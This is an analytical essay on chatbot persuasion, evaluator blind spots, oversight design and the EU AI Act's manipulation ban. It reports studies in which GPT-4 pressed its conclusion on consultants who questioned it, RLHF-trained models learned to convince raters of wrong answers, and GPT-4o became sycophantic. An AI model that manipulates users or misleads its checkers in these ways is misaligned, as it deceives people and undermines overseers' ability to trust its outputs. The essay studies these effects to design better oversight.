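Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *GenAI Advertising* that people can notice a product without recognising an advertisement. They gave each of 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. In the groups with advertisements, 67% to 88% noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One participant who couldn't tell said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of those with labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed the label. Many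 participants objected only after the researchers revealed the advertising, because they hadn't known about it until then. They called it manipulative, and some felt angry or tricked.

The book experiment tested whether people minded by offering them $1 in place of their book. In the persuasion group, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% in the search group, and none of the differences between the five groups was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, but it is weak evidence. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group gave theirs up for $1. The averages also include people who chose unsponsored books, which could hide a lack of enthusiasm among those the chatbot had diverted.

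The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose between book and cash again. The share who chose the book fell by 5.2 points in the persuasion group and by 1.2 points in the search group, though the smaller fall could be due to chance. Of the about 152 people in the persuasion group who had first chosen the book, 26 (about one in six) now took the money. Another five switched from the money to the book. If everyone had already noticed the promotion and accepted it, we wouldn't expect this news to change their minds.

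But the share also fell by 5.0 points in the labels group, where people had known about the sponsorship all along. They may have been reacting to the explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, or doing what they thought the researchers expected. Most people in the persuasion group had already taken the dollar, so they had no book to reject.

Evaluators can better separate noticing promotion from objecting to it by first asking whether the assistant promoted anything, then whether that was acceptable. Instead of offering cash, they can also tell people which books were sponsored and let them swap theirs for any other book they had seen. This would let shoppers show that they want a book, but not the one the chatbot persuaded them to choose.

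## Apply the same test to developers and evaluators

An evaluator planning an experiment like the one with sponsored books will probably try the shopping assistant herself before recruiting anyone. She knows which books it is promoting and has read its instructions, so its praise may seem crude to her. She may decide that it could never sway her, though it might sway the shoppers. Research on the third-person effect and the bias blind spot predicts that she will react this way and attribute her reaction to her expertise.

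She may be right, because knowing how an AI system works could make her harder to persuade. Few studies have tested developers or evaluators, so most of the evidence comes from people who resemble them in some way, such as professionals in other fields or people asked to check a model's answers.

Staff who underrate their own susceptibility could make a company too cautious about its users or not cautious enough, depending on how they reason from their own experience. If they think users are much easier to sway than themselves, they may overestimate the danger to users and support strict protections for them, while seeing no need for any protection for themselves. If they treat their own reaction as a sample of how users will react, they will underestimate the danger. Suppose the assistant moves an evaluator by 5 points and she notices only 1. If she assumes that users are like her, she will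 expect it to move them by 1 point too.

### Ability and the bias blind spot

In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability were no better at seeing their own biases and, if anything, had larger blind spots. They were also generally no less prone to the biases themselves.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison in two experiments with 653 and 404 Americans and Canadians. West and his colleagues had relied on people's own reports of their college admission scores, so Mandel's team gave participants a short reasoning test instead. In both experiments, the correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was a weak 0.20, with ability accounting for about 4% of the variation between people.

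In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues asked 661 Americans how prone they and the average American were to 14 biases. About 85% rated themselves as less biased than average, and only one person clearly rated themselves as more biased. Among the 100 people who also took six tests of decision-making skill, those with larger blind spots did neither better nor worse. Blind spots were somewhat smaller among people with more education and among those who did well on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

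Ability makes the blind spot slightly larger in some of these results and slightly smaller in others, but ability doesn't come close to removing it in any of them.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires create part of the gap. Participants read that people in general show a certain tendency, and may just repeat this when they rate the average person. The statement gives them no specific information about themselves. As evidence, Mandel and colleagues note that about three-quarters of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and that ratings of others varied less than self-ratings. But we would expect much the same if participants sincerely saw more bias in others, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the blind spot would remain outside a questionnaire.

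A large blind spot could even protect an evaluator from a persuasive chatbot. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects from pictures. After each estimate, participants saw what they believed was another person's guess and could revise their own. The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

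People with larger blind spots gave advice less weight. Someone who guesses 10 kilograms, sees a guess of 20 and settles on 13 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. An evaluator with a large blind spot might resist a chatbot's arguments, but she might also ignore a colleague who tells her that the chatbot has changed her mind. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked, people with large blind spots were also the least likely to learn from training meant to reduce bias.

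### Estate agents, doctors and forensic examiners

Professionals have more at stake and more practice than survey participants. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether practice protects estate agents from anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. They asked agents and students to value a house, using information that included a high asking price for some people and a low one for others.

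Psychologists measure anchoring by dividing the difference between the two groups' average estimates by the difference between the numbers they saw. A Learning Day's *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012), which retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account, gives 41% for the agents and 48% for business students. At 41%, raising the asking price by $20,000 would raise the agents' average valuation by about $8,200. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents denied it and took pride in ignoring the price. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports that the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average.

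A seller's asking price may contain real information about a house, so the agents could reasonably have used it, but that wouldn't make their denial any more accurate. They may also have known that the price affected them and kept quiet because clients expect an independent valuation. The experiment can't show whether they were unaware of the influence or were protecting their professional reputations. The same uncertainty applies when an evaluator says she wasn't influenced, since her employer pays her for independent judgement.

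*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an even larger figure for estate agents, 67%. Requarth describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a defendant. The number rolled could not have contained any information about the case, but their sentences followed it. Professional training evidently didn't remove the influence, though Requarth doesn't report what they believed about it.

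Doctors who deal with drug companies are a closer parallel to developers, because they know the companies are trying to influence them. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee surveyed 105 American doctors in specialist training for *Of principles and pens* (2001). Of these, 61% said that drug promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

Both answers could be accurate if promotion influenced only the remaining 39%, and the survey didn't check the answers against what the doctors prescribed. The doctors' behaviour is easier to interpret. Every doctor who considered free pens or conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them. More than two-thirds of the doctors surveyed still agreed that it was appropriate for hospitals to set rules for contact with the industry.

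Orlowski and Wateska came closer to measuring actual influence in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992). A company had invited doctors on free trips to holiday resorts to attend symposia about its drugs. Average use of one drug in the hospital rose from 81 units before the trip to 272 afterwards, and use of another rose from 34 to 87. National use of the drugs didn't show the same pattern over that period. Most of the doctors who went had believed such a trip wouldn't change what they prescribed.

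The hospital's totals don't show which doctors prescribed more, and some may have changed their practice because they learned something useful. The doctors who traveled also weren't a random sample. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing each doctor's prescriptions of a drug at different times. Doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months just after receiving a payment from its maker. That is better evidence of influence, but the researchers didn't ask the doctors whether they had noticed any.

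Members of the public are also more likely than doctors to think that drug companies influence doctors. In *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians*, 53.5% of 1,000 members of the public considered information from drug representatives influential, compared with 14.1% of 1,636 doctors. For restaurant meals, the figures were 56.2% and 10.5%. AI developers and the public might disagree in a similar way about how easily AI persuades developers. That disagreement would be a reason not to rely on developers' introspection for the answer, though it wouldn't show which side was right.

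Forensic examiners' work is perhaps the most similar to an evaluator's, since courts rely on their judgements of evidence. In research that Mandel and colleagues cite, forensic experts considered bias a problem in other experts but saw much less of it in themselves. These are again ratings of perceived bias, not actual bias.

### People who check a model's answers

The evidence on people who work with AI is closer to the evaluators' situation in one way, because it involves the same kind of system. Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and their colleagues studied management consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional clothing company and recommend one of its brands for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 consultants tried to check the model's answers and that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*,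 puts the number of consultants at 244. The figure of 72 may cover only those who challenged the model.

When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it first added supporting statistics and other information. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their observations and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. Further questions produced a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and appeals to partnership. An apology like this could mislead a checker into thinking her objection had corrected the analysis.

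The study records what the model wrote, but a persuasive reply doesn't prove that anyone accepted it. The researchers also didn't assign some consultants to push harder than others. Consultants may have pushed hardest when the model's answer was weakest, or they may have asked for more justification and got it. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that the model dates from 2023. The results give us reason to worry about checking an answer by arguing with the model that wrote it, but they don't show how often this fails or whether newer models behave the same way.

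A better test would give consultants a task with a known answer and compare those who question the model with those who check its answer against the company's accounts. If the first group accepted more wrong answers, the conversation itself would probably be the cause.

In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared people's verdicts with known answers. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people approve of. They then paid people to judge, within a few minutes, whether the models' answers were correct. Some raters checked answers to questions about long stories, and others checked computer programs. Training made the models no better at the tasks but better at convincing the raters. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

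These raters did much the same job as the people whose feedback trains commercial models. Nobody had told the models to mislead the raters, but the models were rewarded for approval, and wrong answers that looked right earned it. The time limit did make the raters easier to fool, and an evaluator with a day to check a program could run many more tests. The models were also small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

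OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. It withdrew the update within days. The company later wrote that its standard tests and users' reactions had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

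This is direct evidence about a developer, though it is the company's own account of a single case. It also counts against the simplest version of the prediction, because some of the experts did notice. The company mistakenly gave their warning less weight than the approval of users, who liked being flattered.

Knowing about AI may not help people judge their own work with it. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the Law School Admission Test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. The researchers measured how well people estimated their scores, not whether ChatGPT had changed their opinions. But an evaluator who overestimates her work with a model may see less need for someone else to check the result.

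People may be swayed by a system even when they know exactly what it is doing. In a 1997 experiment that Requarth retells, B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The researchers repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played, but those players still rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback did. An evaluator who has read a chatbot's instructions to flatter is in much the same position, although she also has a professional reason to resist the flattery.

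The table grades this evidence by how closely the people studied resemble developers and evaluators. The last column shows whether anyone compared how much people were influenced with how much they said they were, which is necessary to test the prediction.

| People studied | Closeness to developers and evaluators | Influence compared with what people said about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey participants rating their own biases | Distant: no AI and no professional task | No |
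| Estate agents valuing a house | Distant: professional judgement, but no AI | Yes |
| Doctors invited on sponsored trips | Distant: professionals who knew a company wanted to influence them | Partly, using totals for a whole hospital |
| Forensic examiners | Moderate: their job is to evaluate evidence, but without AI | No |
| People answering law-school questions with ChatGPT | Moderate: they judged their own work with AI | No, only confidence with accuracy |
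| Consultants questioning GPT-4 | Close: professionals checking a model's answer | No |
| Paid raters judging trained models | Close: the same task as in AI training | No, only verdicts with correct answers |
| OpenAI's staff and testers | Direct, but a single case | No |

Of the available studies, only those far removed from evaluators' work make the full comparison, so the prediction that evaluators underrate a model's influence on themselves is plausible but largely untested. Requarth says nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

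### Where expertise helps

Expertise protects people from some errors. A neuroscientist who asks a chatbot for comments on a grant proposal can tell when it gets the neuroscience wrong. But Requarth argues that she may still not notice when it changes which problems seem important to her. If the chatbot criticises her sample size, she may reject the solution it suggests and still spend the afternoon thinking about sample size instead of the idea behind the project.

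Some experiments also find that able or knowledgeable people are less biased. In the second experiment by Mandel and colleagues, which tested for six biases, participants with higher ability were less prone to three, including anchoring. In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that students who said they knew more about the subject of a quiz question were less influenced by an irrelevant number. Even the estate agents were slightly less anchored than the students, at 41% against 48%, though that difference could be due to chance. In the political experiment by Fisher and colleagues, Democrats who rated their knowledge of AI highly shifted less on one set of topics.

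People who are highly skilled at their usual methods may do worse when the tool changes. Requarth cites research in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. With only six people, this may not generalise. If the researchers identified the best readers from the same unaided readings used for the comparison, some of those readers had been lucky and would have done worse the second time anyway.

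These results suggest that an evaluator's area of expertise matters. Someone who knows traffic policy is well placed to catch a chatbot's false claim about a congestion charge. That knowledge helps less with noticing that the chatbot discusses only the benefits, and training in machine learning may not help with either. A company could test whether its own staff notice these problems instead of assuming that their expertise is enough.

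### How companies assess persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy for dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "medium" after comparing the model's political articles and conversations with material written by people. The model was more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons but not overall.

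In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework. It said the framework was for severe harm, such as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company said it would instead address persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

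Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework lists capabilities that call for extra protection. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Two months later the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The experiments with 10,101 people discussed earlier extend the testing behind that report. Akbulut and colleagues also cite model documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas.

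Even a large experiment leaves much to judgement. To decide whether Gemini has crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, someone has to judge what an odds ratio of 3.44 for reversed views in finance implies about severe harm outside the laboratory. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically test for such harm directly. Their measure of success also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons, so they call it persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. The people who make these judgements need protection from their own biases as much as the people who talk to the model do.

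### What would show that developers are biased

None of these decisions shows that developers consider themselves immune to persuasion. OpenAI's staff could have removed persuasion from the framework because they judged the harm less severe than that of a biological weapon, or because tracking it was inconvenient. Google DeepMind's staff could have added it because they had good evidence of danger, or because they thought the public was gullible. Evidence of bias has to come from how people judge, because the quality of a decision doesn't reveal whether the people who made it were biased.

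A company could test the prediction on its own staff. Suppose 400 employees volunteer for a study run by outside researchers. Half, chosen at random, talk to a chatbot that argues for the congestion charge, and the rest talk to one about cooking. Everyone rates their support for the charge, and those who discussed it also estimate how much the conversation changed their views and how much it would change users' views. The researchers then repeat the study with users.

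The results might look like this:

| | Actual influence | Employees' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 points | 0 points |
| Users | 7 points | 10 points |

These employees would be right that users are easier to sway. But they would have underrated the effect on themselves by 3 points and overrated the effect on users by 3. If they had estimated 3 points for themselves and 7 for users, they would have shown no sign of the bias.

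Another test would check whether people apply a different standard to themselves. Researchers could give all reviewers the same results, but tell a random half that the participants were from the public and tell the rest that the participants were staff at the reviewers' own company. If the first group called a 7-point shift serious and the second recommended no precautions, the size of the effect could not explain the difference. The reviewers might have another reason, such as staff having colleagues who correct them, so the researchers should ask.

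Company records could provide evidence without a new experiment. If testers who found a model unpersuasive had repeatedly predicted smaller effects on users than later experiments measured, they were probably assuming that users would react as they did. If their predictions were too low only when a large product launch depended on the result, commercial pressure would be a more likely explanation.

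### Safeguards for evaluators

Evaluators can protect their verdicts without knowing how biased they are. The simplest precaution is to write down a verdict before talking to the model and again afterwards. A consultant could choose a brand and note her reasons before she opens the chat. She can't reliably recall her first choice later, because people remember their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were.

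The model may have changed her verdict by misleading her or by giving her a good reason. Someone who hasn't talked to it should therefore check her reasons for the change against the original documents. According to Walsh, Randazzo and his colleagues similarly recommend checking facts outside the chat. A team with enough testers can also have a random half of them study the documents twice without using the model. If verdicts change much more among those who used it, the model accounts for the difference, though it may have given them good reasons.

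The people who decide whether a model passes should see only the evidence. One team talks to the model and runs the experiments, and a separate group of reviewers receives the control-group results, the number of people who dropped out and the analysis. The reviewers never talk to the model or read its explanation of its own conduct. A table of averages won't show them that a chatbot threatened someone, so they can also read transcripts. The team should mix in conversations with an ordinary chatbot and remove the labels, so that reviewers judge the text without knowing which model produced it.

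An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the study by Akbulut and colleagues, but such boards exist mainly to protect participants, not to check a study's conclusions about the model.

Evaluators should also fix the threshold before they see any results. Suppose a company decides that a model may not argue about local politics unless the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect lies below 5 points. It tests 200 people per group, whose answers have a standard deviation of 25, and measures an effect of 4 points. The interval runs from about −1 to 9, so the model fails. Without a threshold, someone who found the chatbot unimpressive could approve it because the effect is not statistically significant. If the true effect were 3 points, the company would need about 2,450 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing the model. It can decide whether to run a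 test that large, and who will pay for it, before anyone prefers a particular result.

The company can learn whose judgement to trust by scoring testers' forecasts. Before each experiment, every tester states the probability that the effect will exceed 5 points. Afterwards, each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the effect exceeded 5 points and 0 if it didn't. If the effect did exceed 5 points, a tester who said 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single result proves little, but after 20 or 30 experiments the company will know whether its most confident testers are also its most accurate.

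Finally, no evaluator should count a tester's feeling of being unmoved as evidence that a model is safe. The book experiment shows how little even a failure to notice bias can reveal. Bias was reported by 22.3% of the shoppers whose chatbot had instructions to persuade, and by 10.7% of those whose chatbot merely listed sponsored books first. Suppose an evaluator thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be either kind. If one shopper reports bias, the probability that it is the persuasive kind rises from 50% to 68%:

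22.3 ÷ (22.3 + 10.7) ≈ 68%

If the shopper reports nothing, the probability falls only to 47%:

77.7 ÷ (77.7 + 89.3) ≈ 47%

Professional testers are looking for bias and may notice more of it, in which case a lack of reports from them would be stronger evidence that there is none. Ten independent shoppers who all reported nothing would lower the probability of bias to about 20%, but testers who share an office and have worked on the same model for months are not independent. A tester who feels that something is off should say so, as OpenAI's testers did, and her colleagues should investigate. They still need to run the experiment if she notices nothing.

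## Design oversight that does not depend on people noticing

Suppose the city in the congestion charge example puts a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions before the vote. The city will probably add the usual protections. Residents click to agree before they start, and afterwards they can complain or give a star rating. Each answer is labelled "AI-generated", a notice warns that the chatbot may be one-sided, and an official approves its standard answers. All six rely on a resident or the official being able to tell whether the chatbot is steering people and how far. Often nobody can, so the city also needs protections that work when nobody notices the steering.

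### Consent, complaints and ratings

By asking for consent, the city lets residents decide whether to talk to the chatbot and what happens to their data. But clicking "agree" is poor evidence that they accept the chatbot's influence, because people who don't expect it to sway them see little to agree to. Most of the doctors who went on sponsored trips had believed the trip wouldn't change what they prescribed.

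A notice could state a measured effect, such as "In a test, this conversation raised support for the charge by 7 points on average," but many readers would probably assume the 7 points came from other people. When a decision costs money, a delay may protect people better. A company could wait three days before taking a payment, then ask the customer to confirm it on a page without the chatbot. Some of the influence might have faded by then, and she would have had time to look elsewhere. The delay wouldn't help a customer who had come to think the purchase was her own idea.

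Residents complain only if they notice the steering, object to it and take the time to write. Suppose 10,000 people use each of two chatbots. A clumsy one moves opinions by 2 points and annoys one user in ten, while a subtle one moves them by 8 points and annoys one in a hundred. If a fifth of the annoyed users complain, the city receives 200 complaints about the clumsy chatbot and 20 about the subtle one. If it then withdraws the one with more complaints, it keeps the more persuasive one. Complaints are still worth investigating, because they can reveal problems that people notice, such as a threat or a false claim about the price. But the city shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a chatbot has little influence.

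Satisfaction ratings can be misleading, since people gave higher ratings to sycophantic AI that made them less willing to repair their relationships. The city can use ratings to find out whether answers were clear or quick. To find out whether the chatbot serves residents well, the city could give chatbot users a short quiz on the costs and benefits of the charge and compare their scores with those of residents randomly assigned to read an official leaflet. If the chatbot users supported the charge more than the leaflet readers did but knew only its benefits, the city would have reason to worry, even if they had rated the chatbot highly.

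### Labels on political messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes a salary. The researchers told a random third that an expert AI model had written it, another third that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

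On average, the messages moved people by 9.74 points. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet the message moved them about as far as it moved people who saw no label, with a difference of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The results are therefore compatible with the label cutting the effect by up to about a fifth, but not by half. The label also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

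Some of the 9.74 points may come from people wanting to please the researchers, but that should largely cancel out between the three groups. A bigger concern is that 31% of people who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message. The label therefore changed the beliefs of only about two-thirds of its readers, which would make a small effect harder to detect. The label also called the AI an expert, and a plainer label might have put more people off.

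Labelling a message as AI may make it slightly less persuasive than labelling it as the work of a human expert. Messages with the AI label moved people 1.04 points less than those with the human label, and 1.82 points less when the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the labels. Neither difference was statistically significant, though older people did respond significantly less to the AI label than to the human one. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that most labelling laws would leave human writing unlabelled, so the relevant comparison for policy is between the AI label and no label.

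Other studies of labels have found different results, partly because they measure different things. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. But people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still change their attitudes as much as before. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. More worryingly, The Debrief reports a finding that disclosing the use of AI made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

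People may still want to know who or what wrote a message, and a label gives them that information. In the EU, the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark their output, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. In the United States, two labelling bills introduced in 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

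A label could also disclose the chatbot's goal, such as "This chatbot has instructions to win support for the charge." That is more relevant to voters than the author's identity, but there's little reason to expect it to solve the problem, because warning people that autocomplete was biased did not reduce its effect. The city would do better to remove those instructions.

### Training people to resist

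Training has worked better than warnings in some experiments, particularly when it showed people their own mistakes. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught people to tell legitimate appeals to authority in advertisements from illegitimate ones, such as those that present someone as an expert on a subject he knows nothing about. In their first study, the illegitimate advertisements persuaded people less after the training, and the legitimate ones persuaded them more. In the second study, the resistance lasted, carried over to new advertisements and appeared outside the laboratory.

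The third study dealt with the illusion that only other people fall for such tricks. Showing participants that a misleading advertisement had just fooled them produced the greatest resistance. In Pronin's Stanford study, students read that people in general overrate themselves, and most decided they were exceptions. That is harder to claim when researchers point to your own answer.

The method suits tricks that people can recognise once they know what to look for. Coutinho and Sagarin (2007), in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, adapted it to illegitimate scarcity tactics, and a similar lesson might help against a chatbot that invents a deadline. It would probably help less against a chatbot that leaves out a proposal's drawbacks, since users would see nothing on the screen to recognise.

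Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers, then pick whichever of two acceptable answers earns the higher reward. They also see manipulative examples and write persuasive messages. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money without naming a particular cause, and one recommended a "featured" hotel.

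People who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). The share of people persuaded falls by less than the odds do. Among those who had watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that asked for money without a cause. If the overall odds ratio applied to them, the tutorial would lower that to about 22%, or about a third fewer people.

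The effect could be much smaller, since the interval almost reaches 1. Participants knew that nobody would take real money from them, and they met the chatbots right after the tutorial, so we don't know whether the resistance holds when money is at stake or whether it lasts. They had also just practised persuasion and may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist. The tutorial also lowered success rates for the charity chatbot, so it may make people warier of all persuasion, including persuasion they would welcome.

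Fan and colleagues couldn't explain the effect by people's scores for AI literacy or trust in AI. More surprisingly, people who had done the tutorial rated the chatbots as slightly more persuasive than people who hadn't (5.21 against 4.85 on a seven-point scale, *p* = 0.052), although the chatbots persuaded fewer of them.

If the city wants to train its residents, it should test the training with a real decision some weeks later. It should also check that people still respond to good arguments, because ignoring everything the chatbot writes leaves them no better informed than believing all of it.

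### Approval by a person

The official who approves the chatbot's answers can also be persuaded by them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training a model for human approval made paid raters accept more of its wrong answers. If the official approves everything, the approval record doesn't show whether the answers are good or she is easy to convince.

The city can measure how many faulty answers the official catches by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 50 answers with known faults into a month's queue, and she catches 30 of them, or 60%. If the chatbot also produced 20 faulty answers, we would expect her to miss about 8. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the city should copy them from faults that people found later. It should plant omissions as well as false statements, and count how many sound answers she rejects, because an official who rejected everything would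 catch every error. It would also help if she wrote down her own verdict before reading the AI's reasons, as testers should.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI intended to influence how people vote. Overseers are supposed to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. Awareness of a bias has done little to correct it in the experiments, so a minimum catch rate would be a better requirement. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, has postponed these duties for this category until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS.

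### What EU law prohibits

The AI Act also bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". This distortion must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

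All of these conditions must hold at once. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. They also recommend reading the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

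"Beyond a person's consciousness" does not cover all unnoticed influence. Most of the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques involve hidden stimuli, such as images that flash by too fast to see. A chatbot's words are visible, even when the reader doesn't realise how they affect her opinion. One example, misdirection, means drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice the rest. This is close to how the chatbots in the book experiment played down unsponsored books, but a court might not accept the comparison, and choosing the wrong novel would hardly count as significant harm.

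The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques is more useful here, because it applies whether or not the victim noticed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban protects even people who know about a technique but can't resist it. According to the guidelines, the ban also applies when no human intended the manipulation, since a system may have learned it from training data that contained many examples.

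The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also examine how a model tries to influence people, because its behaviour is what evaluators can reliably observe at that stage. They also regard an attempt to get around someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails.

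The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It kept the ban and added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also give the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

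### Proving a breach without the victim's testimony

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authorities, but the authorities can also act on their own initiative. They may have to, because someone who doesn't notice an AI's influence won't complain about it. Even if she did, she couldn't reliably testify that she made a decision she "would not have otherwise taken", in the Act's words, because people are bad at judging what they would have done otherwise. Comparing randomly assigned groups can show whether the AI changed decisions across a group as a whole.

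The other conditions don't depend on the victim's memory either.

| What an authority has to show | Evidence that doesn't rely on victims |
|---|---|
| The system used a manipulative or deceptive technique | Conversation logs, the system's instructions and the records of its training |
| The objective or effect was to distort behaviour | For an objective, company documents. For an effect, a randomised comparison with a version that lacks the technique |
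| People were less able to make an informed decision | Lower scores on a quiz about price, risks or alternatives than in the comparison group |
| Significant harm happened or was reasonably likely | Records of payments, debts or missed treatment, compared between the groups |

An answer for the group as a whole may be enough for a ban that protects "a person or a group of persons". It is harder to use on behalf of one victim who wants compensation, though it can sometimes show that her decision was probably due to the AI. In the book experiment, 61.2% of the persuasion group chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of the search group. Among the people in the persuasion group who chose one, the share who would not have done so on the search page is at least:

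(61.2 − 22.4) ÷ 61.2 ≈ 63%

If all we know about a shopper is that she was one of them, the chatbot more likely than not made the difference. If a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition from 30% to 35%, the same calculation would give only a 14% chance that it made the difference for a given signer. That is a minimum, but the comparison would not show that the true figure was higher, so these figures alone would not satisfy a court that required a probability of more than half.

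Significant harm may be the hardest condition to prove, since researchers can't ethically cause it in an experiment. But Akbulut and colleagues suggest that harms too small to matter much to one person can add up across a society. If an assistant talked a million people into wasting €5 each, an authority could argue that the harm to the group was significant, though this would go against its own guidelines, which advise reading the ban narrowly.

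### The fear that other people are weak

People who overrate AI's influence on others may support unnecessary restrictions. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, participants tried to tell automated accounts from real users, without feedback on their answers. Afterwards, they rated the bots' influence on others at 3.5 out of 5, up from 3.1, and on themselves at 2.3, up from 2.0. The share who wanted the strictest rules rose from 27.1% to 38.6%.

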